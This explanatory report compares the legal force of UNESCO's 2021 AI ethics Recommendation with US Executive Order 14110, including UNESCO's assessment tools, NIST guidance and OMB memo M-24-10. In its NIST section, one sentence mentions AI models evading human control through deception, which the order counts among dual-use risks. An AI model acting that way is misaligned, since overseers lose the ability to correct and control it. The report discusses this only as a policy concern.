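# The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and US Executive Order 14110: Legal Force, Influence and Revocation

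## What a UNESCO recommendation and a US executive order can require

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is a set of principles and policy advice for governments. In Paris on 23 November 2021, 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote. Two years earlier, the member states had instructed UNESCO's Director-General to prepare the text. It opens with general values such as human dignity and moves on to eleven areas of policy, from impact assessment to health care.

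Executive Order 14110 was a directive on AI to the US federal government. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. Most of those pages assign tasks to federal departments, many with deadlines. Section 4.2(a) extended beyond the government by directing the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful AI models to provide information.

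The term "non-binding" is accurate for the UNESCO Recommendation but at best half right for the 2023 executive order, though it is often applied to both.

### Conventions, recommendations and the duty to report

Lawyers sort written norms into hard law and soft law. Hard law, such as a treaty in force, a statute or an agency regulation, creates legal obligations that a court or an official can usually enforce. Soft law is a written norm that states or international bodies adopt without making it legally enforceable. A government that disregards it breaks no law but may lose standing with other governments. International organisations produce both kinds. The OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations’ Practices* reports that some 50 of them have produced around 70,000 instruments, whose names and legal effects vary widely. An instrument's name is therefore a poor guide to its legal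 force, and readers have to check the rules of the body that issued it.

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the latest edition of a 1945 treaty, gives the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, two instruments under Article IV. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally consent to it as law. A recommendation needs only a simple majority. It is not ratified and does not oblige states to carry out its contents. The rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) define a recommendation as a text in which the Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites" member states to apply them at home.

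Under the same rules, if a draft convention wins a majority but falls short of two thirds, the Conference may decide to convert it into a draft recommendation. Every principle in the draft could survive the conversion, and only the obligation to obey would be lost. A recommendation can therefore be as long, detailed and demanding in tone as any treaty, even though states have not agreed to be bound by it.

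UNESCO's General Conference chose a recommendation for AI from the start, not as a fallback after a failed convention. Under its rules, the Conference chooses the type of instrument at one session and votes on a text no earlier than the next ordinary session, normally two years later. In November 2019 it asked for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation", and governments negotiated the wording over the next two years knowing that it would not bind them.

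Member states did take on two smaller duties, because UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, attaches them to every recommendation. Under Article IV, each member state "shall submit" a new recommendation to its competent authorities within one year of the close of the session that adopted it. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so the deadline for the AI text was 24 November 2022. The constitution does not define the competent authorities, which will usually be the legislature or ministry with power over the subject, and they remain free to take no action. Article VIII adds that each member state "shall submit" reports on the action it has taken on recommendations and conventions, at times set by the General Conference, which receives and considers the reports under Article IV. A government may thus decline to follow the Recommendation, but it must still report to UNESCO on what it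 did, even if it took no action.

Neither article sets a penalty for failing to report. The constitution does take away a member state's vote in the General Conference if it falls far enough behind on its contributions, so the governments that wrote it could also have set a penalty for unsent reports.

UNESCO's experience with its older texts suggests that a reporting duty without a penalty is weak but has some effect. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders (2024), in *Evaluation of UNESCO’s Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector’s Conventions and Recommendations*, examined six conventions and three recommendations on culture. All member states must report on the three recommendations every four years. The evaluators, who work for UNESCO's own oversight service, found that too few states replied to show reliable regional or global patterns. The replies were self-reported and hard to verify, and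 many consisted of yes-or-no answers. Workload was part of the problem, since an average of 56 people per country contributed to the reporting. Still, response rates had risen for nearly all the instruments since the previous round. These findings concern museums, heritage and artists, so reporting on the AI recommendation could go better or worse.

Some advocates describe a stronger obligation. *UNESCO instruments*, a guide from the campaigning group Right to Education, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO recommendations. That may be a fair description of the pressure a government feels after joining a unanimous decision, but the obligation is not a legal one, and a citizen could not enforce it in court.

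### Where an executive order gets its force

Unlike a UNESCO recommendation, an executive order needs only one person's signature, and some people have to obey it at once. The US Constitution never mentions executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington and the practice is now accepted. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only if it draws on a power the president already holds. That power must come either from Article II of the Constitution, which covers matters such as running the executive branch and commanding the armed forces, or from a statute in which Congress gives it to the president.

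The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that power. Courts still use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

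The 2023 order's opening line invokes only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", which is enough for directing departments. Where Biden wanted something from private companies, he named a particular statute. For the information demand in section 4.2(a), he cited the Defense Production Act of 1950. Richards uses the same Act as an example of power delegated by Congress. It lets the president prioritise defence-related contracts and allocate materials, and Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic. A court can still review whether a statute gives the president the power he claims. The 2023 order cited the Act as a whole, without identifying the section that would let the Commerce Department collect reports from AI companies.

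An executive order mostly binds people who work for the president. It operates much like an instruction from the head of an organisation to its staff, and an official who ignores it answers to the White House. Its reach is limited even within the government. The definitions in the 2023 order exclude independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress gave some independence from the president. The order only "encouraged" these agencies to consider acting on the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, "as they deem appropriate". An order can place a duty on companies and private citizens only where a law lets the president or an agency do so.

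Section 13, which closes the order, limits it further. Agencies were to carry out the order consistently with existing law and only as far as Congress had provided money. Under the last clause, the order does not "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law" against the government or anyone else. Such clauses are routine in modern orders and keep a president's management of the executive branch out of the courts. If the Commerce Department had missed its 270-day deadline for publishing safety guidelines for AI developers, a campaign group that wanted the guidelines could not have sued under the order, because the department answered to the president for meeting the deadline.

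People whom the government acts against are better placed. They do not need a right under the order, because they can claim that an agency acted against them without lawful authority. As Richards explains, they usually sue the agency that carries out the order. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies, does not apply to the president. Challenges to an order itself also sometimes succeed. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a Trump order that would have withheld grants from cities with so-called sanctuary policies on immigration was unconstitutional, because the power to spend belongs to Congress. An AI company that objected to a demand under section 4.2(a) could have made similar arguments, whatever section 13 provided.

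An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or cancels it. A president can cancel it immediately with another order, without consulting Congress. Richards traces one rule through four presidents. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Only Congress can prevent such reversals, by writing the content of an order into a statute. It had not done so with section 4.2(a) by January 2025, so Trump could revoke that section with another order. The Recommendation is harder to undo because no single government can repeal it, although any government can ignore it.

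### Four questions for any text

Whether a text is binding depends on whom it addresses, what verb it uses, what authority it rests on, and what follows a breach. It is best to assess each sentence separately, because a long document can contain sentences of very different legal force.

The Recommendation's policy advice begins with the sentence "Member States should introduce frameworks for impact assessments". This sentence is addressed only to states, although UNESCO also offers ethical guidance to companies and everyone else involved in AI. The verb "should" expresses a recommendation, and the General Conference resolution that gives the text its authority recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". A state can therefore hardly breach it, and one that introduces no such framework risks no more from UNESCO than some embarrassment in its next report. The chapter on monitoring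 leaves governments to check their own progress and mentions ethics commissions and observatories as things they "may wish to consider".

Whether a provision binds a state depends on the legal authority behind it, so the Recommendation's occasional use of stronger verbs does not make parts of it binding. It says, for instance, that governments and companies "must respect human rights instruments" and that no process in the life of an AI system "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims". Unless another law imposes the same duty, these verbs only add emphasis. Where a state does have a legal obligation to respect a human right, the obligation comes from a treaty it has ratified, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, and the state had that obligation before the Recommendation was adopted in 2021. The Recommendation's final paragraph leaves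 all such obligations unchanged.

Under section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order, "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" certain companies to provide information on the AI models they are developing. The order requires the Secretary to act, and the Secretary must in turn require the companies to report. The president's authority over the executive branch would normally be enough to bind the Secretary, but the president cannot give the Secretary a power that the president lacks, so the demand on companies needed the Defense Production Act.

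The consequences of a breach also differed for the Secretary and the companies. A Secretary who failed to issue the demand would have had to explain the failure to the president, and section 13 gave outsiders no way to compel the Secretary to act. A company that refused to answer would have been resisting a demand made under a statute. Section 4.2 itself named no penalty, so any punishment had to come from the Act. The duty on companies was therefore less straightforward than an ordinary regulation, but much stronger than a statement of what they "should" do.

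Section 4.1 of the executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body within the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for developing AI safely, but companies did not have to follow them. Section 2 lists eight principles that agencies "shall" adhere to, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which gives officials considerable discretion. The entire UNESCO Recommendation is non-binding. The order was binding in its instructions to federal agencies and its demand for information from the companies building the largest models, but not in its guidance for companies or its encouragement to independent regulators.

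## What the UNESCO Recommendation says and how it is carried out

### Drafting and negotiation, 2020–2021

UNESCO drafted the Recommendation with outside experts in 2020, and governments negotiated it in 2021. In March 2020 the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 specialists to an Ad Hoc Expert Group. The group helped write the draft during a year of wide consultation, according to UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. The group revised the text by September, and UNESCO sent it to member states.

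The draft then went to a special committee of technical and legal experts designated by member states, according to Kaushik's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The committee revised the draft and on 25 June 2021 approved it for the General Conference, which adopted it that November. UNESCO's web page dates the adoption one day later than the Recommendation itself does.

The preamble's sentence on ethics and innovation is one example of how the text changed during drafting. In the draft that UNESCO (2020) was circulating by July, attention to ethical concerns was supposed to encourage innovation "anchored in moral values and ethical reflection". The September draft from UNESCO (2020) placed human rights ahead of those values. The version that UNESCO (2021) put before the General Conference added "fundamental freedoms" to human rights. It also stated that ethics should not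 hamper "innovation and development", whereas the earlier drafts had mentioned only innovation. The General Conference kept the sentence unchanged. The references to rights connected the text to treaties that many states had already ratified. "Development" may mean the development of AI or the economic development of poorer countries, which is a constant concern elsewhere in the document.

### US membership of UNESCO

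The United States was not among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. The United Nations also has 193 members, but UNESCO's membership in 2021 included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members, and did not include the United States, Israel or Liechtenstein.

The US stopped paying its contributions in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013 because of the arrears. The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in October 2017, and US membership ended on 31 December 2018. The US, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, therefore had no vote on the Recommendation.

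The Biden administration took the US back into UNESCO in July 2023, as its 194th member. The US did not have to accept the AI text separately. By rejoining, it became one of the governments the text addresses. On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration announced another withdrawal. The State Department objected to what it considered divisive social and cultural causes at UNESCO, and to Palestine's membership. Under UNESCO's constitution, a notice of withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following calendar year. The US is therefore still a member in early December 2026, but its membership will end on 31 December unless it takes back the notice.

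### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs, and its main chapters run from the general to the specific. Paragraphs 13 to 24 set out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Paragraphs 25 to 47 set out ten principles, including proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. According to paragraph 10, the principles make the values concrete enough to use in policy.

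Paragraphs 50 to 130 contain the policy advice, in eleven areas:

- ethical impact assessment
- governance
- data
- development and international cooperation
- the environment
- gender
- culture
- education and research
- communication and information
- the economy and labour
- health and social well-being

The Recommendation's treatment of the environment shows how its values, principles and policy chapter connect. The value, in paragraph 17, says little more than that people should protect ecosystems. The matching principle, in paragraph 31, calls for continuous assessment of AI's effects on sustainability. The policy chapter is much more definite. Under paragraph 84, governments and companies should assess the carbon footprint and energy use of AI systems, along with the effects of mining the raw materials. Paragraph 86 asks for evidence that an application will have its intended effect,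 and says that "AI should not be used" where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate.

Values and principles can conflict, as UNESCO acknowledges in paragraph 11. Publishing the data behind a medical system, for example, might make the system easier to scrutinise but also expose patients. The Recommendation calls for a case-by-case assessment guided by proportionality and human rights, and any limit on a right must have a basis in law. It does not rank its principles, which is probably unavoidable in a text for 193 governments, so two governments can weigh the same principles differently and both plausibly say they are following the Recommendation.

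Paragraph 1 restricts the Recommendation to ethical questions within UNESCO's mandate, which covers education, science, culture and communication. This is why the Recommendation discusses museums, endangered languages and school curricula at length but does not address weapons.

### Why the text has no fixed definition of AI

The Recommendation describes AI systems as those that can process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Its examples include machine learning and older techniques such as scheduling, search and optimisation. Paragraph 2 states that the Recommendation does not aim to give a single definition of AI, because such a definition "would need to change over time" as the technology developed.

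This approach has worked fairly well. ChatGPT appeared a year after the Recommendation, and the text covered chatbots without amendment. Some passages fit chatbots better now than they did in 2021. Under paragraph 127, people should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system. Under paragraph 128, governments should raise awareness of how people attribute human qualities to AI, especially when children are involved.

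The Recommendation's description of AI is so broad that nobody can say exactly which systems it covers. A hospital's rota software does scheduling and optimisation, so it arguably falls under the same description as a system that diagnoses cancer. This does little harm while the Recommendation is only advice, because governments can concentrate on the systems that worry them. A law that puts duties on particular companies needs a firmer boundary, so a legislature that wants to borrow from the Recommendation has to draw one itself.

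### Provisions specific enough to work as rules

Much of the Recommendation could never serve as a rule. Paragraph 23, for example, calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which no inspector could check. A few provisions, however, specify whether a particular practice should happen, and a legislature could copy them into a statute after some work on the details.

The best-known provision is the last sentence of paragraph 26, which reads "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and using the rating to decide how to treat them, for instance whether they may buy a train ticket. The sentence has no exceptions, not even for national security. News coverage at the time, such as Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*, called it an explicit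 ban. That is an overstatement, because the sentence uses "should" and the Recommendation is voluntary. Paragraph 26 also defines neither term, so a government with cameras and face recognition in every railway station could argue that it is looking for particular suspects and that this is not *mass* surveillance.

The Recommendation addresses life-and-death decisions in three paragraphs, which differ in strictness. Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" when a decision may involve life and death or its effects are hard to reverse. Under paragraph 36, people should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to AI, which allows exceptions. The health chapter is stricter. Under paragraph 123(e), humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. None of these provisions specifies how closely the human must review a decision, so a doctor who approves hundreds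 of automated diagnoses a day would comply with the wording while hardly serving its purpose.

Paragraph 36 allows people to hand over control in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, but they cannot hand over responsibility. Paragraph 35 asks states to ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company.

Paragraph 68 therefore advises that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Companies have it as well as people. If an AI system had it too, the company behind a harmful system might argue that the victim should sue the system, which may own nothing. The paragraph's wording is weaker than most summaries suggest. States should "take into account" that AI should lack legal personality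 when they develop their regulations, but the paragraph does not directly recommend that they enact a rule to that effect.

The Recommendation covers impact assessment in the most detail. States should introduce frameworks for identifying the benefits and risks of AI systems, including effects on human rights, labour rights and the environment (paragraph 50). Developers should broadly test systems that could threaten human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if needed (paragraph 51). Governments should adopt a regulatory framework that sets out an assessment procedure, particularly for public authorities, that includes external review (paragraph 53). For public bodies, the assessment should start with whether to use AI for the task at all, and states should prohibit any use that would violate their human rights obligations (paragraph 57).

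Some lesser-known provisions are just as concrete. Under paragraph 38, a person should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Under paragraph 120, a developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when exporting to a country that has none.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology, step by step

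Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation commits UNESCO to producing two tools to help states apply it. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a whole country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system. UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a questionnaire with a work plan. An assessment begins when a government asks for one or UNESCO's field office proposes it. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, because the assessment will need data from several ministries. It also sets up a national team, ideally with members from government, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO itself. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support.

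After a launch event and training, the team works through the questions. Five general ones come first, on matters such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government has plans to implement the Recommendation. The rest fall into five "dimensions":

- **Legal and regulatory.** Does the country have a national AI strategy, a data protection law and rules for buying AI systems? Can courts or regulators demand information about how a system works?
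- **Social and cultural.** How large is the gap between men and women in internet use? Is there enough online material to train AI in the country's official and indigenous languages?
- **Scientific and educational.** How much does the country spend on research, and what do its schools and universities teach about AI and its ethics?
- **Economic.** How much do companies spend on AI services, and is there a strategy for workers whose jobs AI may change?
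- **Technical and infrastructural.** What share of people have electricity, mobile coverage and internet access, and how many data centres are there?

Many answers are numbers that UNESCO can fill in beforehand from public datasets. The legal questions need more judgement. A country that reports having an AI strategy then answers ten follow-up questions, including whether it has a budget, whether anyone has assessed its effectiveness, and whether it requires impact assessments before deployment in certain areas. These follow-ups are among the better features of the method, since a strategy without money or a responsible office may never be carried out.

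Participants in a mid-term workshop look for missing information, and a wider group sees a draft at a concluding workshop. UNESCO's experts write the resulting country report and roadmap in consultation with the government. The roadmap recommends which institutions, policies or laws the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report in its online observatory and does not rank countries. Governments can ask for another assessment to measure their progress.

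Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, according to the *RAM Methodology* page of ILIA, the Latin American AI index. The questionnaire's legal dimension covers how public bodies share data. In a paper submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reports that Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and governance, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. The social dimension includes a question about policies on AI's environmental impact, and Chile had none. The assessment also found large gaps in public bodies' knowledge of how to govern technology, and a lack of information on how technologies affected children, women and sexual minorities.

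UNESCO's paper attributes these gaps to the poor coordination on data. That is plausible for the missing information on vulnerable groups. It is less clear that better data sharing would have produced an environmental policy, which also requires a ministry willing to pursue one. Still, the findings, such as agencies' inability to share data securely, are specific enough for a government to know roughly what to fix.

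India's assessment shows more clearly who answers the questions. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* describes a report that UNESCO developed with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. A law firm, Ikigai Law, served as implementing partner, and the team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched the report together at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. Although the consultation was broad, the ministry helped to present a report on policies for which it is partly responsible.

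### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The Ethical Impact Assessment, which UNESCO published in 2023, is also a questionnaire. It is meant mainly for public officials who are buying an AI system, though developers can use it too. The project team answers the questions, preferably before committing to a system.

Suppose a city wants software that ranks applications for housing benefit. Officials first answer scoping questions about what the software is for, whom it will affect, who is in charge of the project and whether AI is a proportionate way to do the job. If a simple checklist would work equally well, the city has a good reason to use that instead, since under paragraph 26 the method should be proportionate to its aim.

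If the project goes ahead, the officials go through the Recommendation's principles one by one and record the harms they foresee and their safeguards. Under fairness, they check whether the software ranks some groups lower without good reason. Under human oversight, they name the people who can overrule it. Under transparency, they plan how to tell applicants that software affected the decision and how to give them reasons. They produce a written assessment, which under paragraph 53 should be open to the public "where appropriate".

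Under UNESCO's work plan, the national team learns about the Ethical Impact Assessment at the concluding workshop of the readiness assessment and discusses whether to adopt it. This order makes sense, because an impact assessment is of little use in a country where no office has the staff to read it or the authority to stop a bad purchase. But it also means the tool that deals most directly with AI systems comes last. In its 2025 paper, UNESCO described a project with European Commission funding that was piloting both tools in 18 countries.

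### How many countries have taken part

When UNESCO published the readiness questionnaire, it planned to help at least 50 countries, according to Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy*. By November 2025, UNESCO counted more than 70 countries carrying out an assessment. ILIA lists 14 in Latin America.

The number of countries that have finished is certainly smaller, since "carrying out" covers everything from a launch event to a final draft. At least seven have published reports or had findings quoted by UNESCO. UNESCO's paper gives results for Chile, Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. India has published its report, and so has Bangladesh, where UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out on 23 November 2025.

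Donors pay for much of this work. Three projects of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, cover four, five and six countries. Japan's government has paid for pilots in six countries, then for a further twelve countries, and for six more under a second project. Adding the European Commission's 18 brings the total to 57 countries, if none is counted twice. According to the questionnaire, each assessment depends on the available budget. A state's participation may therefore reflect donors' funding choices as much as its government's enthusiasm for AI ethics.

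The findings that UNESCO has quoted from the assessments are mostly about what countries lack:

| Country | Finding |
|---|---|
| Senegal | Women make up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| South Africa | 15% of people have basic computing skills, against a global average of roughly 44% |
| Indonesia | Research and development receives 0.2% of GDP, and the country needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
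| Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas have internet connectivity, against 44% in urban areas |

In Senegal, the effects went beyond the universities. According to UNESCO, farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from French-speaking cities did not work properly in rural areas and in local languages. This finding links a gap in the data to a harm that the Recommendation's fairness principle is supposed to prevent. The other figures, on skills, money and infrastructure, matter for AI policy, but a development agency could have collected them without the Recommendation, and many such numbers in the questionnaire come from existing datasets.

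Readiness assessments are voluntary and separate from the reports that all member states must submit to UNESCO under its constitution. The first round of those reports on the AI Recommendation was due around the General Conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 30 October to 13 November 2025, four years after adoption. The response rate matters, as it did in UNESCO's surveys on culture, because the states that do not reply may well have the least to report.

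### The Riyadh forum of September 2026

UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, after earlier forums in Prague, Kranj (Slovenia) and Bangkok. The agenda included a review of progress and of the financial and technical obstacles to applying the Recommendation, according to Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026).

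The main product was a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI research and ethics centre in Riyadh. They issued it after a closed meeting at a forum that drew more than 60 ministers and international representatives, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) reports that the statement calls on countries to keep building on the Recommendation and on UNESCO to do more to help them write national strategies. It also asks for special attention to developing countries, notably in Africa, and for efforts to narrow gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure. These are requests for help and cooperation, and the Recommendation remains voluntary.

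Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, also presented the host country's record at the opening. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's Arabic report, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), he listed a 2021 law on personal data, a set of AI ethics principles from 2022 that he described as consistent with the Recommendation, and a 2026 national framework for managing AI risk. The data law dates from the same year as the Recommendation, so it is very unlikely to be a result of it. The 2022 principles are more likely to be, although governments were adopting such principles well before UNESCO had a text.

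UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, was less upbeat at the opening. She told delegates that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

### Is the Recommendation too weak to matter?

Critics of soft law complain that the Recommendation is vague, that governments report on themselves, and that states face no consequences for ignoring it.

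The charge of vagueness is fair for much of the text, but the provisions on social scoring and legal personality are clearer than many laws. They still lack definitions, which UNESCO has left to others. In paragraph 64, for example, UNESCO asks states and international bodies to develop standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency. Without such standards, there is no agreed way to disprove a government's claim that its systems are safe and transparent.

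Self-reporting is a more serious weakness. Under paragraph 131, each state monitors its own policies. The readiness questionnaire involves independent consultants, but it measures whether a country is prepared to govern AI, not whether its government follows the Recommendation. None of the questions in the legal dimension concerns social scoring, mass surveillance, life-and-death decisions or legal personality for AI. A government could run a large social scoring system, answer every legal question truthfully and still appear well prepared because it has a strategy, a budget and a data protection law. Impact assessment is the only rule-like provision the questionnaire covers directly, with a question on whether the national strategy requires it.

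*Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking its decisions and that this weakens accountability. The finding concerns UNESCO in general, but it is relevant to the Recommendation because the Recommendation's effect depends entirely on follow-up.

UNESCO responds that help works better than punishment when countries start from such different positions. In a leaflet on the Recommendation, UNESCO (2023) argued that the monitoring chapter and the two assessment tools would ensure real change. Before the Riyadh forum, UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, told Ajel News that countries were increasingly turning the principles into policies, strategies and institutions.

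This argument has some merit. Many governments have few officials who understand AI, and a penalty would not give Kenya more data centres or Senegal more women in engineering. Sanctions might also have kept states from agreeing to the text. The programme went from a plan for 50 countries to work in more than 70 within about two and a half years, which is an achievement for a voluntary programme.

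The number of assessments doesn't show whether they brought about the change UNESCO promised. To show that, UNESCO would need to repeat the assessment in a country such as Chile, which its methodology allows, and find that ministries now share data securely or that a policy on AI and the environment exists. It would also need to establish that the assessment contributed to the reform, since the government may have planned it anyway. A repeat assessment could show change on paragraph 26 only if UNESCO first expanded the legal questions to cover whether the government uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

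## What Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies to do

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave named officials specific tasks, most of them with deadlines, whereas the UNESCO Recommendation left governments to decide whether and when to act on its advice.

### From eight principles to dated tasks

The text in the Federal Register opens with eight principles. In short, the federal government should:

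- make AI safe and secure
- promote innovation and competition
- support workers
- advance equity and civil rights
- protect consumers
- protect privacy and civil liberties
- manage its own use of AI responsibly
- lead internationally

The tasks are in sections 4 to 11 of the order, which each correspond to one principle, from safety in section 4 to leadership abroad in section 11. The order typically assigns each task to a named official and specifies a deadline and a product. For example, section 4.3 gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. The Treasury released its report on 27 March 2024, a day early.

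*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), divides the order into 150 requirements. More than 50 federal bodies led at least one. Offices close to the president led 25 requirements, and the Commerce Department led 24. About 72% of the requirements had a fixed deadline, nearly always within a year. The largest group, with 21 requirements, covered hiring and keeping AI specialists in government, because agencies would struggle to meet the other requirements without them.

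Agencies responded with guidance, reports, proposed rules and new bodies. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members from business, government, universities and civil rights groups. Few of these actions placed new duties on the public, because a proposed rule binds no one until the agency has considered public comments and issued a final version.

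The exemption for independent regulatory agencies in section 3 mattered because those agencies hold most of the power on some subjects. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, regulates automated phone calls. Biden encouraged it to act against robocalls that use AI but did not order it to.

### NIST's companion for generative AI

In January 2023, nine months before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a general guide to managing AI risk, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress had called for it in a 2020 statute. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it. It divides the work into four functions:

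- **Govern:** set policies and responsibilities across the organisation.
- **Map:** work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a hospital and an advertising agency could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

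NIST had written most of the framework before ChatGPT appeared. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST asked the public for information in December 2023, published a draft in April 2024 and approved the final version on 25 July, one day before the deadline.

The companion, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, false answers that a model presents with confidence, leaks of personal data, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Tables list suggested actions for each risk. For example, an organisation might set minimum performance levels for release,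 plan how to halt a system whose risks turn out to be unacceptable, or protect employees who report serious dangers to public safety.

NIST limited the companion to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced systems. This kept the advice practical, but the companion's twelve risks do not include models evading human control through deception. The order includes models that could do this in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, its term for a general model that could seriously threaten security or public health.

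Voluntary guidance like this gains force mainly when a body with more authority adopts it. OMB and the Department of Homeland Security both drew on the original framework for their tasks under the order, and some state laws now cite it.

### The OMB memoranda on agencies' own AI

Section 10.1 gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Agencies must follow OMB memoranda, although the order uses the word "guidance". OMB issued the first memorandum under this section, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed.

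The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the memorandum included all nine elements Biden had asked for. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer and report publicly on its compliance. The 24 largest also had to set up AI governance boards and write AI strategies.

The strictest part of M-24-10 concerned AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB listed uses that it presumed to have such effects, such as controlling a dam or helping decide who receives public benefits. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to these uses. They had to assess a system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have someone independent evaluate it, monitor it in use and train the staff who operate it.

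If a system affected people's rights, agencies also had to check it for discrimination and consult the people affected. They had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and give them a way to have a human reconsider the decision. Section 10.1 had already listed most of these practices, which came from the NIST framework and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding 2022 White House document.

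Many of the steps resemble UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. The main difference is that M-24-10 required an agency that skipped the steps to stop using the system. For example, if a department used software to help decide disability claims and could not show that it worked equally well for different groups of claimants, the department would have had to fix the problem, stop using the software, or obtain an extension or a waiver.

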